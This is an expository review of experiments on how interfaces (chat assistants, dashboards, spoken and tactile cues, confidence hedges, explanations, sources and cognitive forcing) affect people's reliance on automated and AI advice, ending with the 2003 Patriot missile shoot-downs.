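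The experiment didn't test the illusion directly. A direct test could ask participants to rate their understanding, write out how the model reaches a decision, and then rate themselves again. A sharp fall in the ratings would suggest that the first was inflated. If ratings fell more after a chat than after a dashboard, the case against fluent conversation would be much stronger.

The language-model group also used a different mix of explanations. Its members used the general explanations, which show how a feature affects predictions across all applicants, an average of 3.6 times each. The average in the scripted chats was about 14, perhaps because the menus always listed the options in the same order. The language-model group made more use of explanations about the specific case. An explanation of why this applicant failed may be more persuasive than a chart of how income affects applicants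 in general, however it is delivered. The low self-reliance could therefore come partly from the explanations people read rather than from the conversation.

The 61 people in that group asked 1,946 questions, or about three for each application. The software had suggested around 40% of them. In some of the others, participants asked for the assistant's opinion, such as whether it thought an applicant was creditworthy. If the assistant then repeats the loan model's verdict, a participant could easily mistake it for a second opinion, even though it comes from the same model. Tiredness might also have contributed, since these participants spent an average of 62 minutes on the study.

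### How the results fit together

The experiments seem to disagree about whether conversation saves time because they used chat for different tasks. Conversation can be a quick way to look up a figure but a slow way to examine one. In the factory study, the chatbot replaced a search, so a short exchange could be enough to complete the task. In the loan study, participants already had an answer, and the chat gave them more to read about it.

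The studies also involve different kinds of checking. Managers were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could check its result with another tool, and the students wanted a dashboard when they needed to be confident. Both preferences are sensible, because a dashboard of machine records can contradict a chatbot's conclusion. The five loan explanations couldn't contradict the prediction, because they all described the reasoning of the model that made it. When the model was wrong, they gave the reasons for a wrong answer. The loan dashboard had the same limitation, which is probably why self-reliance fell there too. The operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the machine's conclusion, and a graphical interface may or may not contain it.

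Stated intentions don't reliably predict whether people will look at that evidence, as shown by the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning. A manager who says she would verify a chatbot's answer may not do so when she is busy. Figliè and colleagues gave each manager only one interface, so their experiment couldn't test this.

The factory experiment used GPT-4o and the loan experiment used GPT-4, both of which are now old. GPT-4o had to find the records, compare the machines and produce the answer, so a more capable model could raise the chatbot group's score on the three-crew task, possibly by a lot. That score is therefore weak evidence of what current chatbots can do. In the loan experiment, GPT-4 only explained predictions from a separate model. A newer language model would not change the accuracy of those predictions but would probably describe them more fluently, which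 could make overreliance worse if He and colleagues are right about the illusion. A newer model might also detect that the reasons for a prediction are weak and warn the user, but only if its designers instruct it to check for this.

Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two interfaces for managers. The chatbot would answer a question, name the indicators it used and open the matching view of the dashboard. A participant in the earlier study described a similar split, with the dashboard for when you don't yet know what to ask and the chatbot for when you do. The design is reasonable because it puts independent figures one click from the answer and leaves them on the screen.

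The loan study gives one reason not to expect too much from a combined interface. Its chats already displayed charts, and people still abandoned correct answers. A combined interface would have to show the operator something that could prove the answer wrong, such as the runner-up's figures or the raw records, before she accepted the conclusion. The researchers have yet to test whether a link to the dashboard is enough to make people look at it.

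## Experiments with speech, touch and head-worn displays

Unlike the factory managers and loan participants, people who supervise vehicles or fly aircraft often can't give a screen their full attention. Speech or vibration can reach them while they look at something else. Good evidence shows that these signals help people find targets and react faster, but there is much less evidence on whether people notice when spoken or tactile advice is wrong.

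### A chat assistant for underwater vehicles

Operators of autonomous underwater vehicles can't see the machines they supervise, and the acoustic link is often too slow to carry all the data they need. SeeTrack, a commercial display from SeeByte, combines a map with a status table. In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) added a chat assistant called MIRIAM beside this display.

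An operator can ask MIRIAM where a vehicle is, what it has done, how a survey is progressing, when the mission will end and what is wrong with the hardware. MIRIAM replies in single sentences, for example that retrieval is 58 minutes away or that the vehicle has completed 20% of a survey. It also sends unprompted warnings about faults and low batteries, and keeps the critical ones pinned on the screen. It runs on fixed rules and templates, so it doesn't improvise answers as a language model can.

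Sixteen SeeByte employees who had worked on the original system tried the chat and SeeTrack together. They watched a recorded mission simulation at eight times normal speed, which the experimenter paused to ask eight questions. The questions covered Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, from the current progress of the mission to whether the battery would last until recovery. Participants answered 85% correctly on average. They used the chat for an average of 6.3 answers and SeeTrack for 3.9, with answers that drew on both included in each figure. Those who used the chat more also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for how strongly each person preferred to think in diagrams.

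Robb and colleagues present this as evidence that adding conversation to a graphical interface can improve awareness. But every participant had both, so the study can't show how they would have done with SeeTrack alone. The correlation could also mean that people who were good at phrasing questions got more out of the chat. That skill mattered because MIRIAM answered only 86% of requests appropriately, or 79% counting misspelled requests and questions outside its subject.

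The score is also an uncertain measure of awareness. In the usual version of Endsley's technique, the displays go blank during the questions, so people have to answer from memory. Robb and colleagues say their participants extracted information from the interface, which suggests that they could look up the answers. Finding the battery level in two seconds is useful, but an operator who can do so may not have noticed that the level was falling.

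One participant commented that MIRIAM reported a "general electric fault" but couldn't explain what it was. Robb and colleagues later added definitions and explanations. Another participant liked using the chat to confirm what he saw on the map. This check would catch a misreading of the map but not a faulty sensor, because the chat and the map used data from the same mission.

MIRIAM was a typed chat, so users had to look at a screen. One participant suggested sounds for critical alarms, and later versions added speech.

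### Spoken advice and over-trust

Bogg's doctoral thesis at Coventry University, *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface* (2021), tested speech in an aviation simulator, where participants managed traffic with the help of a software agent. The first of three studies compared spoken messages with text under four divisions of work, from manual control to supervising the agent. The second tested the effect of having participants speak to the agent, and was named after *shisa kanko*, the Japanese railway practice of pointing at things and calling out their status. In the third, the agent's messages also included its reasoning.

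Bogg reports that the agent's voice improved performance, decisions and trust. The voice also made people more willing to adopt the agent's recommendations, which helps only when they are right. Adding reasons to the spoken messages prevented over-trust and unsafe behaviour. This suggests that a voice interface should give reasons with its advice without waiting for the operator to ask.

In the loan study, explanations had the opposite effect and made people give up right answers more often. The results may differ because an air traffic controller who hears that two aircraft are converging can check by looking at them, while the loan explanations only described the model's own reasoning. The participants in Bogg's simulator studies also included colleagues from his university, who may have behaved differently from working controllers.

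Bogg measured situation awareness with Endsley's technique, and the scores were unusually low even though people performed well and made good decisions. He concludes that the technique may be invalid and that decisions are a better measure of awareness. But the low scores could be accurate, because people who follow advice that is mostly right will make good decisions even if they know little about the traffic. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to look at decisions made after wrong advice, when following the voice no longer produces a good result.

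A spoken result can also sound more conclusive than it is. In *Team Players*, a trade article from February 2026, Strachan imagines a naval officer who sees an underwater vehicle's silhouette and asks an AI to analyse the image. A voice names the vehicle and adds, "Ninety-eight percent match," and the officer orders a strike.

Like the detector's 95%, that figure leaves out the base rate. If the system recognised 98% of hostile vehicles and wrongly flagged 2% of other contacts, and one contact in 50 was hostile, half of its matches would be wrong. The voice could tell the officer this in a couple of seconds. The officer's own recognition of the silhouette is further evidence, but it comes from the same image, so a misleading image could cause both the officer and the system to make the same mistake.

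The scene is fictional, but Strachan reports that the US Defense Innovation Unit has announced a $100 million prize challenge for software that turns plain language into tasks for groups of autonomous vehicles. He warns that language models tend to fill gaps in what people tell them. An operator who uses speech therefore has to consider whether the machine interpreted her words correctly, as well as whether its answer is right.

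### The US Army's 25% target

The US Army Research Laboratory set a target of improving crews' understanding of robotic combat vehicles by at least 25% over the existing control software. Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, divide that understanding into four parts: what a vehicle is doing, the sequence of actions it intends, its goals, and the reasoning and limits behind its choices. They planned new visual displays first, then sound and touch cues.

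In a companion note, Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020) tested two of the visual displays on ten civilian employees at desktop computers. With the old software, participants saw only a line connecting the vehicle's start to its destination and had to draw the route they thought it would take. With the new route display, they saw the full planned route and then drew it. The average area between the drawn and actual routes fell from about 6.2 hectares (6,866 map squares, each three metres wide) to about 1.1 hectares (1,195 squares).

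These averages represent an 83% fall in error. Perelman and colleagues call this a 319% improvement, but an error can't fall by more than 100%. The fall is still far above the target, though participants with the new display only had to copy the answer, and the researchers acknowledge that the remaining error came from the drawing. The display gives crews information they need, but the test doesn't show that they could predict what the vehicle would do if something blocked its route.

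The second display compared routes on criteria such as ease of movement, radio signal and avoidance of roadside bombs. Participants looked at a route and chose which of four sets of criteria the software had used to plan it. This better tests whether people understand the machine's reasoning, because the display didn't show the answer. Performance improved by 15.89% on average, short of 25%. Some of that gain could have come from practice, since everyone did 44 trials without the display and then the same 44 with it.

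The project passed its target on an easy test but missed it on a harder one, and neither test involved sound or touch. *Researchers improve human-AI interaction for combat vehicles* (2020), from the Army Research Laboratory, says that active-duty soldiers had tested some of the laboratory's designs, but gives no percentages. The laboratory had yet to hand over some designs to the vehicle programme, including the sound and touch cues.

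### Signals that point to something

The Army's reason for wanting those cues is clearest when one vehicle reports an enemy to another. Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright explain that the report gives the enemy's distance and direction from the reporting vehicle, so every listener has to work out where the enemy is from their own position.

Suppose a soldier is facing east, and a robotic vehicle 200 metres north of her reports an enemy 300 metres east of itself. The enemy is about 360 metres from the soldier and 34 degrees to her left. Working this out takes time and usually a look at the map. A belt with eight evenly spaced motors could instead show her where to look by vibrating at her front left. It wouldn't identify the target, because each motor covers a 45-degree sector, which is about 280 metres wide at that distance.

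The soldier also can't see the calculation behind the belt's signal. If the software had placed the robotic vehicle 200 metres too far south, at the soldier's own position, the front motor would vibrate instead, and the pulse would feel as definite as a correct one. With a radio report, she can at least compare the sender's position with the map.

In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi sensory cues* (Hancock, Mercado and colleagues, 2013), 60 people looked for targets on several screens with no cue, a tactile cue, a sound, or both together. Compared with no cue, the combination improved search speed by more than 43% and reduced errors of omission by 86% and errors of commission by more than 77%. The study measured errors in finding targets, which differ from the errors people make when they trust a machine's wrong advice.

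More than one laboratory has found this benefit. *Comparing the effects of visual-auditory and visual-tactile feedback on user performance* (Burke, Prewett and colleagues, 2006) pooled 43 studies of feedback through more than one sense. A student thesis by de Rooij describes a meta-analysis in which adding touch to visual feedback shortened reaction times and improved performance scores. This fits what multiple resource theory predicts for signals that use a free sense.

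Much of this research studies skilled movement rather than how people judge advice. *The benefits of multimodal information*, a meta-analysis of visual and tactile feedback, cites experiments in which people fitted a virtual peg into a hole or tracked a signal. Faster reactions in such tasks are good evidence for simple alerts, but they provide little evidence about whether someone can understand a complicated message through the skin.

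### How much a vibration can encode

If a person can tell $N$ equally likely signals apart without mistakes, each signal carries $\log_2 N$ bits of information. A belt that pulses at one of eight positions therefore carries three bits per pulse. Using three rhythms for different levels of urgency gives 24 signals, or about 4.6 bits each.

In principle, that is enough to send context as well as an alert. One example is the earlier message that the manager should stop Machine 4, that Machine 7 is a close second and that the data are three days old. With six machines, five possible runners-up, three degrees of closeness and four ages of data, there are 360 possible messages, which need about 8.5 bits. A designer could send each message as four pulses, with the position of each pulse giving one part.

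The four pulses are hard to read. If the manager identifies each pulse correctly 90% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she gets all four right only about 66% of the time. She also has to remember the first pulse while she waits for the fourth, which takes attention away from her main task.

I-Connect007, an electronics trade site, describes an armband that conveys words by stretching the skin, squeezing and vibrating. After less than two hours of training, users could recognise most of the words. But learning words is much easier than following an argument at work, and decoding them would compete with reading or conversation for verbal resources.

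A vibration code can also convey only the messages its designer prepared, however good the motors are. A special rhythm could mean "low confidence", which would usefully prompt the manager to check before she acts, but it couldn't explain why confidence is low. A rhythm for "high confidence" would come from the same system as the result, so it wouldn't be independent confirmation. A vibration can direct her to the shift log or the machine itself, but it can't give her the information she would find there.

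### Touch combined with speech or a headset

Designers can use touch for the alert and another channel for the content. CSIRO's *Natural Communication with Spot* describes speech, touch, gesture and augmented-reality interfaces that Callum Bennie and three other students at Australia's national science agency built for Spot, a four-legged robot, between late 2022 and early 2023. Speech let a person question the robot in ordinary language, while vibrations delivered selected status updates to someone busy with another task. This division is sensible, but the work was preliminary. A first user test can reveal that people misunderstand a vibration or that the robot mishears them, but a controlled comparison would be needed to show whether people understand the robot's situation better than they would with a screen.

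Robots that guide blind people are a demanding test of these interfaces, because the user can't fall back on a screen. In *See Spot Guide* (2024), participants could understand a Spot robot's actions through the handle they held, but the researchers wanted a better two-way voice interface to convey more of what the robot's cameras and sensors detect. In *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025), spoken explanations significantly improved the users' experience. Participants also found gentle collisions with the robot useful, because these helped them locate it.

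When the robot turns, its handle turns too, so the user feels what the machine is actually doing. A wristband vibration that means "turning left" is only a report, and it can be wrong. Direct contact therefore gives the user better evidence than a coded signal. Spoken explanations lack this advantage, because a user who hears that a chair blocks the way often can't check whether it is there. If explanations improve the user's experience, that doesn't show that people would notice a false one.

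Head-worn displays can convey more than a pulse or a short sentence. A pair of smart glasses could show "Machine 4" above the machine, with the runner-up and the age of the data underneath, and the text would stay there while the manager looked at the equipment. She could then compare the advice with what she sees more easily than she could using a dashboard in an office. But the text takes up focal vision and can cover what she should be looking at. The wristband for guiding a robot, described earlier, worked alongside augmented reality for a similar reason, since the vibration could draw attention and the picture could supply the detail.

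The Automotive Research Center's *Dynamic Allocation of Information Through Auditory, Visual and Haptic Interfaces*, a project with the US Army that began in 2025, is studying how to divide information among the senses for crews inside closed vehicles. In 2026, USAARL, the Army's aeromedical laboratory, reported on an experiment with 24 Army aviators that compared displays that showed the automation's state and reasons with displays that didn't. It measured workload, situation awareness and trust. These are the right measures, but the experiment varied what the display showed, not whether the information arrived by screen, voice or touch.

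### Measuring what happens when the cue fails

Among these studies, Bogg's finding on over-trust comes closest to showing how people handle wrong advice from a voice. None of the studies gave people the same wrong advice through a voice, a wristband, a headset and a screen, or compared how many problems people missed when each of these gave no alert.

A fair test would need a group without cues, as in the flight experiment, and a main task that keeps people's eyes elsewhere. The experimenter would also have to report results separately for the occasions when the cue failed. Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright cite a 2014 experiment with imperfect cues as one in which cueing improved performance, but an average improvement can hide poor results when the cue fails.

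An example shows how much depends on them. Suppose that people without cues miss 10% of problems, and that a working cue reduces this by 86%, as in the search experiment, to 1.4%. Suppose also that they miss 41% of problems when the cue fails, as students with the automated aid did in the flight experiment. The cue stops being useful at the failure rate $f$ where

$$0.014(1-f) + 0.41f = 0.10$$

which is about 22%. A cue that failed 5% of the time would reduce missed problems from 10% to 3.4%, although about 60% of those remaining would be ones it hadn't signalled. If people with a wristband missed 80% of unsignalled problems instead of 41%, the highest tolerable failure rate would fall to about 11%.

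## Experiments on showing the context of a result

An operator who sees only a result cannot tell whether to doubt it. If she could, advice that is wrong 5% of the time would do little harm. Designers have therefore tried adding a statement of confidence, an explanation or links to sources. Others make her pause before she accepts the advice, or help her earlier, while she is still working out what to do. Several of these remedies reduced errors in experiments, but people still often followed wrong advice. Each remedy also takes more of the operator's attention than a less obtrusive interface would.

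### Confidence in words and numbers

When a language model answers a question, it also produces probabilities from which software can estimate how likely the answer is to be right. Chat assistants rarely display that estimate, so readers have to judge from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' judgements with these estimates. Each of the 301 participants read 40 answers to exam-style or trivia questions, written by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

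Calibration error measures the average gap between how confident people are and how often the answers are right. The formula sorts $N$ estimates into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and weights each group by its size:

$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}(B_m) - \text{accuracy}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose the maintenance manager reads 100 answers from her assistant. She is 90% sure of 60 of them, but only 60% of those are right. She is 60% sure of the other 40, and half of those are right. Her calibration error is 0.6(0.3) + 0.4(0.1) = 0.22.

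Discrimination is the probability that a reader is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A general warning that the assistant makes mistakes could reduce the manager's calibration error by lowering her confidence in everything, but it wouldn't improve her discrimination because she still wouldn't know which answers to doubt.

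The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 for discrimination, while people who read ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it. Readers were also overconfident about the exam-style answers, although the choice of questions may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions across the whole range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Readers used to a more reliable assistant would have overestimated the models' accuracy at first.

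In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were more confident when the models sounded surer and when the explanations were longer, even though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words. This is good news for light interfaces, because a nine-word hedge fits on a watch or in a spoken reply.

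Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the hedge happened to match the model's actual confidence. Calibration and discrimination improved in these cases, but people's own answers to the exam-style questions didn't. Across those experiments, participants agreed with the model in 82% of responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. The manager is in a stronger position because she can send someone to look at the machine when she doubts a result.

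No participant used an assistant that matched its hedges to its confidence throughout, so it is unknown how people would respond to one over weeks of use. The experiments also tested hedges only in words. A phrase like "somewhat sure" could mean 55% to one person and 80% to another. A percentage is more precise, and an operator can compare it with a threshold for action.

*Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) reviews earlier experiments and reports that information about a model's uncertainty has repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on it. But AI is often wrong with high confidence, so the figure can mislead. The second Qazi trial combined a numerical rating with other signals. Neither that trial nor the work by Steyvers and colleagues gave some people a percentage and others a verbal hedge for the same answers, so the main argument for numbers is that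 they are more precise.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation should expose a wrong answer, because the reasons given for it should be bad. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In the study, 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's replies in advance, using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and made half of them wrong. Each reply gave an answer, either alone or with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

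| Added to the answer | People correct when Theta was right | People correct when Theta was wrong | Wanted to ask a follow-up when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 25.6% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But when Theta gave both sources and an explanation, most of the protection against wrong answers disappeared.

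Even when Theta was wrong, an explanation more than halved the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, because they felt they had been told enough. This is a problem for chat assistants that leave the operator to ask for context.

Most people didn't use the sources either. Participants opened at least one in about 26% of the cases that offered them, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta gave sources without an explanation, people opened them in 27.9% of cases where it was wrong and 28.2% where it was right, so they weren't checking wrong answers more often than right ones. On questions that Theta got wrong, people who opened a source were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. When people opened sources, they spent about two minutes on a question instead of one. People who open sources may be more careful in general, so the links might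 explain only part of the difference in accuracy.

When people opened a source, they were still wrong on 63% of the questions that Theta got wrong, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, where people follow a machine without looking at the evidence against it, from strong automation bias, where they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Both could have contributed, but some participants may simply have opened a long page and missed the relevant line.

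Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the self-contradictory replies, compared with 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. Kim and colleagues hadn't planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways too. They suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions.

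These results don't mean that designers should remove explanations and keep only the sources. If the percentages in the table held no matter how often the assistant was right, sources alone would produce more correct answers only when it was right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate assistant, explanations would lead people to accept more additional right answers than additional wrong ones. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and the percentages come from unusually hard questions. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, and Theta's answers without explanations or sources were more convincing when they were wrong.

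*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the task alone. Zhang found a similar limit in an experiment where 200 people read short biographies and guessed each person's profession with AI advice. Explanations that showed which features had influenced the AI reduced overreliance on easy cases, helped less as cases got harder, and tended to increase overreliance on the hardest ones. Explanations had no significant effect in another experiment by Zhang's team, which used brain recordings from 34 people to estimate how hard they found each image-recognition task.

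So an explanation helps least when the operator has no idea of the answer, which may be why she consulted the machine. She needs something she can check quickly, such as the runner-up's score. A paragraph on why downtime matters makes the recommendation sound better but gives her nothing to compare with the shift log. The explanations in the loan study had the same fault.

Context can also protect people less as they get used to a system, because they may stop reading the caveats. Zhang describes a further test with 47 people, who made 50 decisions about professions either in one session or in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. In both groups, people became faster, agreed with the AI more often and followed more of its wrong advice as they went on.

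### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing is a term from medicine for interrupting a quick judgement at the moment of deciding, for example with a checklist or a diagnostic time-out. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice with 199 participants, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

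Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. One version of this design also showed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was unsure. The forcing designs made people decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people with a forcing design and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to waiting or asking. The percentage made no significant difference either.

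Over all the questions, however, forcing made little difference: people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the advice was good. That drop is small and could be due to chance. If it is real, and all mistakes do equal harm, forcing is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With a more reliable system, it would be worthwhile only for decisions where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

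In ratings collected by Buçinca and colleagues, people found the forcing designs more complex than the simpler ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but no more difficult. They were slightly less willing to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but that difference wasn't statistically significant. These ratings are milder than the description in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which calls the most effective designs "often perceived as frustrating, complex, or cumbersome". The better evidence of a trade-off is that people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

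The benefit also depended on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. On the strictest measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best substitute, forcing raised accuracy when the advice was wrong from 2% to 11% for people high in this trait. For everyone else, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups clearly improved at finding the right ingredient.

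Later evidence is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly among those with a low need for cognition. In another study it cites, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw all of it. Withholding information can make people think, but it can also remove what they need to find the mistake.

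*How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, by Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, gives a reason why deciding before seeing the machine's advice may not be enough. The operator and the machine still analyse the problem separately. When the advice appears, she has to reason backwards from a finished answer to judge whether it makes sense, and by then she may be attached to her own answer.

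### Reflection machines

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* recommends a form of friction called a reflection machine, which gives no answers but asks the operator why a recommendation was made, whether the data could be read another way and which facts the system may have missed. In the factory, it might ask the manager whether anyone had seen Machine 4 running this week. Holmberg and colleagues also discuss the idea as a way to support people's reasoning without automating it. Both papers present arguments rather than experiments, so neither shows that reflection machines reduce errors.

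The reflection machine could be biased too. It might ask about the wrong risk or frame the choice badly, and the operator might trust it as she trusts the original advice. The paper responds that the operator has less to defer to, because these systems challenge people to think and don't output facts. It adds that developers have become better at keeping language models within a set topic.

The answer is only partly convincing. One of the paper's own examples is a reflection machine that points out inconsistencies in a patient's data, and a claim that data are inconsistent can be false. Questions also influence people. If the machine asks, "Have you considered Machine 7?", the manager could easily take the question as a recommendation.

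Repetition is a more practical problem. In Skitka's flight experiment, the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no significant difference, and a standard question after every recommendation could prove just as ineffective. A question about a particular conflict in the data is more likely to work, because the operator can't answer it out of habit. According to the paper, reflection machines don't suit decisions that people must make within seconds. Most alerts on a wristband or in a cockpit require such decisions, but a maintenance manager planning her afternoon usually has time to consider a question.

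### Helping with the decision instead of recommending one

All of these remedies start from a finished recommendation and are meant to make people examine it. Zhang argues that this is the wrong place to start, because reviewing a recommendation adds a task to making the decision. Pilots made the same complaint in interviews, saying they wouldn't trust an AI blindly but didn't want to question every recommendation during an emergency either.

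Zhang's main case is the diversion, in which a flight can't reach its destination and the pilots have to choose another airport. Interviews with eight pilots showed that this decision begins long before anything goes wrong, as pilots keep track of nearby airports during normal flight and make sure they always have a usable alternative. A system that gives advice only in an emergency doesn't support this earlier work.

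Zhang's team therefore designed a display that stays on throughout the flight. It lists the surrounding airports with their weather, runways and flight times, and marks possible problems without naming a best choice. The researchers compared four versions with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator:

- A plain table of airports and their data, with no AI.
- Recommendations that appeared in an emergency.
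- Continuous hints about problems at each airport.
- Continuous hints, with recommendations added in an emergency.

Each pilot used one version in three scenarios. In the third, the AI rated Hanover as the best airport but didn't account for heavy traffic there, which made it a poor choice. Significantly more pilots chose Hanover with recommendations alone than with the plain table. Pilots with continuous hints, with or without recommendations, were more likely to avoid Hanover than those with recommendations alone. But they still chose it more often than pilots with the plain table, so the AI's assessment narrowed pilots' thinking even when it didn't include a recommendation.

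Recommendations alone didn't save time compared with continuous hints, because pilots had to review the recommendations. In the second scenario, pilots with both hints and recommendations decided faster. They had already formed a plan, and the recommendation confirmed it. Zhang concludes that a system can recommend an option, but should wait until the operator has worked through the problem herself.

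With four versions and 32 pilots, each group had only about eight people, so one or two choices could noticeably change a comparison. The study also did not test a simpler remedy for the AI's error, which came from a known limit. A line reading "traffic not considered" might have led some pilots to check Hanover before choosing it. The flight-path assistant in the MITRE guide gives this kind of warning about the wind. Comparing that line with continuous hints would show whether pilots need a different kind of support or just a better label.

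Like calm technology, continuous support keeps information at the edge of the pilot's attention, but it shows far more than the pilot needs at the time. Pilots look at the display many times during uneventful flights, which prepares them for a flight when something does happen.

### Three ways to show context

These remedies require very different amounts of attention. A verbal hedge takes nine words, and an enforced wait takes 30 seconds. Opening a source was associated with an extra minute per question, and continuous support needs a permanent place on a display. A designer who wants an unobtrusive interface can't provide all of them for every result, and has to choose whether the context appears always, on request, or only when the system is unsure.

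The maintenance manager's assistant could work in any of these ways. If it always shows context, it tells her, "Stop Machine 4; Machine 7 scored almost as high, and the data are three days old." If it shows context on request, it says only "Stop Machine 4" unless she asks for more. If it shows context only when unsure, it usually gives the short answer but adds the runner-up when the top two scores are too close to separate.

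In the earlier example, Machine 4 scores 0.720 and Machine 7 scores 0.715, with a margin of error of 0.05, so the system can detect that the result is uncertain. It therefore shows the runner-up under the "when unsure" design, as it does under the "always" design. Under the "on request" design, the manager learns about Machine 7 only if she thinks to ask.

In the other case, a faulty sensor logs Machine 4 as offline for most of the week. This puts its score far ahead of Machine 7's, so the system's confidence is high and it shows no context. The manager is worse off than if every result came with context, because the words "based on one sensor" might have led her to check the shift log. If context were available only on request, she would have to ask for it.

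A rough calculation shows how much depends on whether she reads what the system shows. Suppose it makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. Reading the context takes 20 seconds and lets her spot half of the wrong ones. Suppose also that she asks for context a quarter of the time, without knowing when to ask, much as people opened Theta's sources. Finally, suppose the system marks its 20 least certain recommendations. If its confidence separates right from wrong about as well as the models' did in the work by Steyvers and colleagues, with a discrimination of 0.75, those 20 would include about five of the 10 wrong ones. (This assumes that the confidence scores for right and wrong advice follow bell curves of equal width.)

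| Design | Times she reads the context | Reading time | Wrong recommendations she spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shown, and she reads it every time | 100 | 33 minutes | 5 |
| Always shown, but she reads it a quarter of the time | 25 | 8 minutes | 1 or 2 |
| On request, and she asks a quarter of the time | 25 | 8 minutes | 1 or 2 |
| Shown when unsure, and she reads it every time | 20 | 7 minutes | 2 or 3 |

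Always showing context catches the most errors, but only while the user keeps reading it. Once she reads it only a quarter of the time, it does no better than showing it only when she asks. Showing context only when the assistant's confidence is low makes the best use of her time. This still leaves about five wrong recommendations among the 80 shown without a caveat, and she may trust those more because she has learned that the assistant adds a caveat when its confidence is low.

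None of these experiments compared the three designs using the same context. In the closest evidence, Buçinca and colleagues found no significant improvement from displaying a confidence percentage only when the AI was unsure, and Tatasciore and colleagues found no benefit from letting people choose how much to see. Showing more every time also has little support, because added length and explanations raised people's confidence in wrong answers.

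A mixed design seems more promising than any of the three alone. The assistant could include a close runner-up and the age of the data in every answer and provide the rest on request. Its warnings shouldn't depend only on its own confidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* uses the term "defeaters" for signals that an output may be unreliable, which prompt the operator to check it against other indicators. In the factory, software could compare the sensor with the shift log and warn the manager when they disagree, whatever confidence the assistant reports. This takes more work to build than a confidence display, because someone has to connect the shift log to the assistant and decide which disagreements justify interrupting the manager.

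## Accidents and deployed systems

An independent check on a machine's output helps only if it reaches the operator in time. In March 2003, the crew of a US Army Patriot missile battery had about a minute to decide whether to fire at a symbol on their radar display. The communications equipment that would have shown them more of the surrounding air traffic was still on its way from the United States.

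### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at threats. Early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

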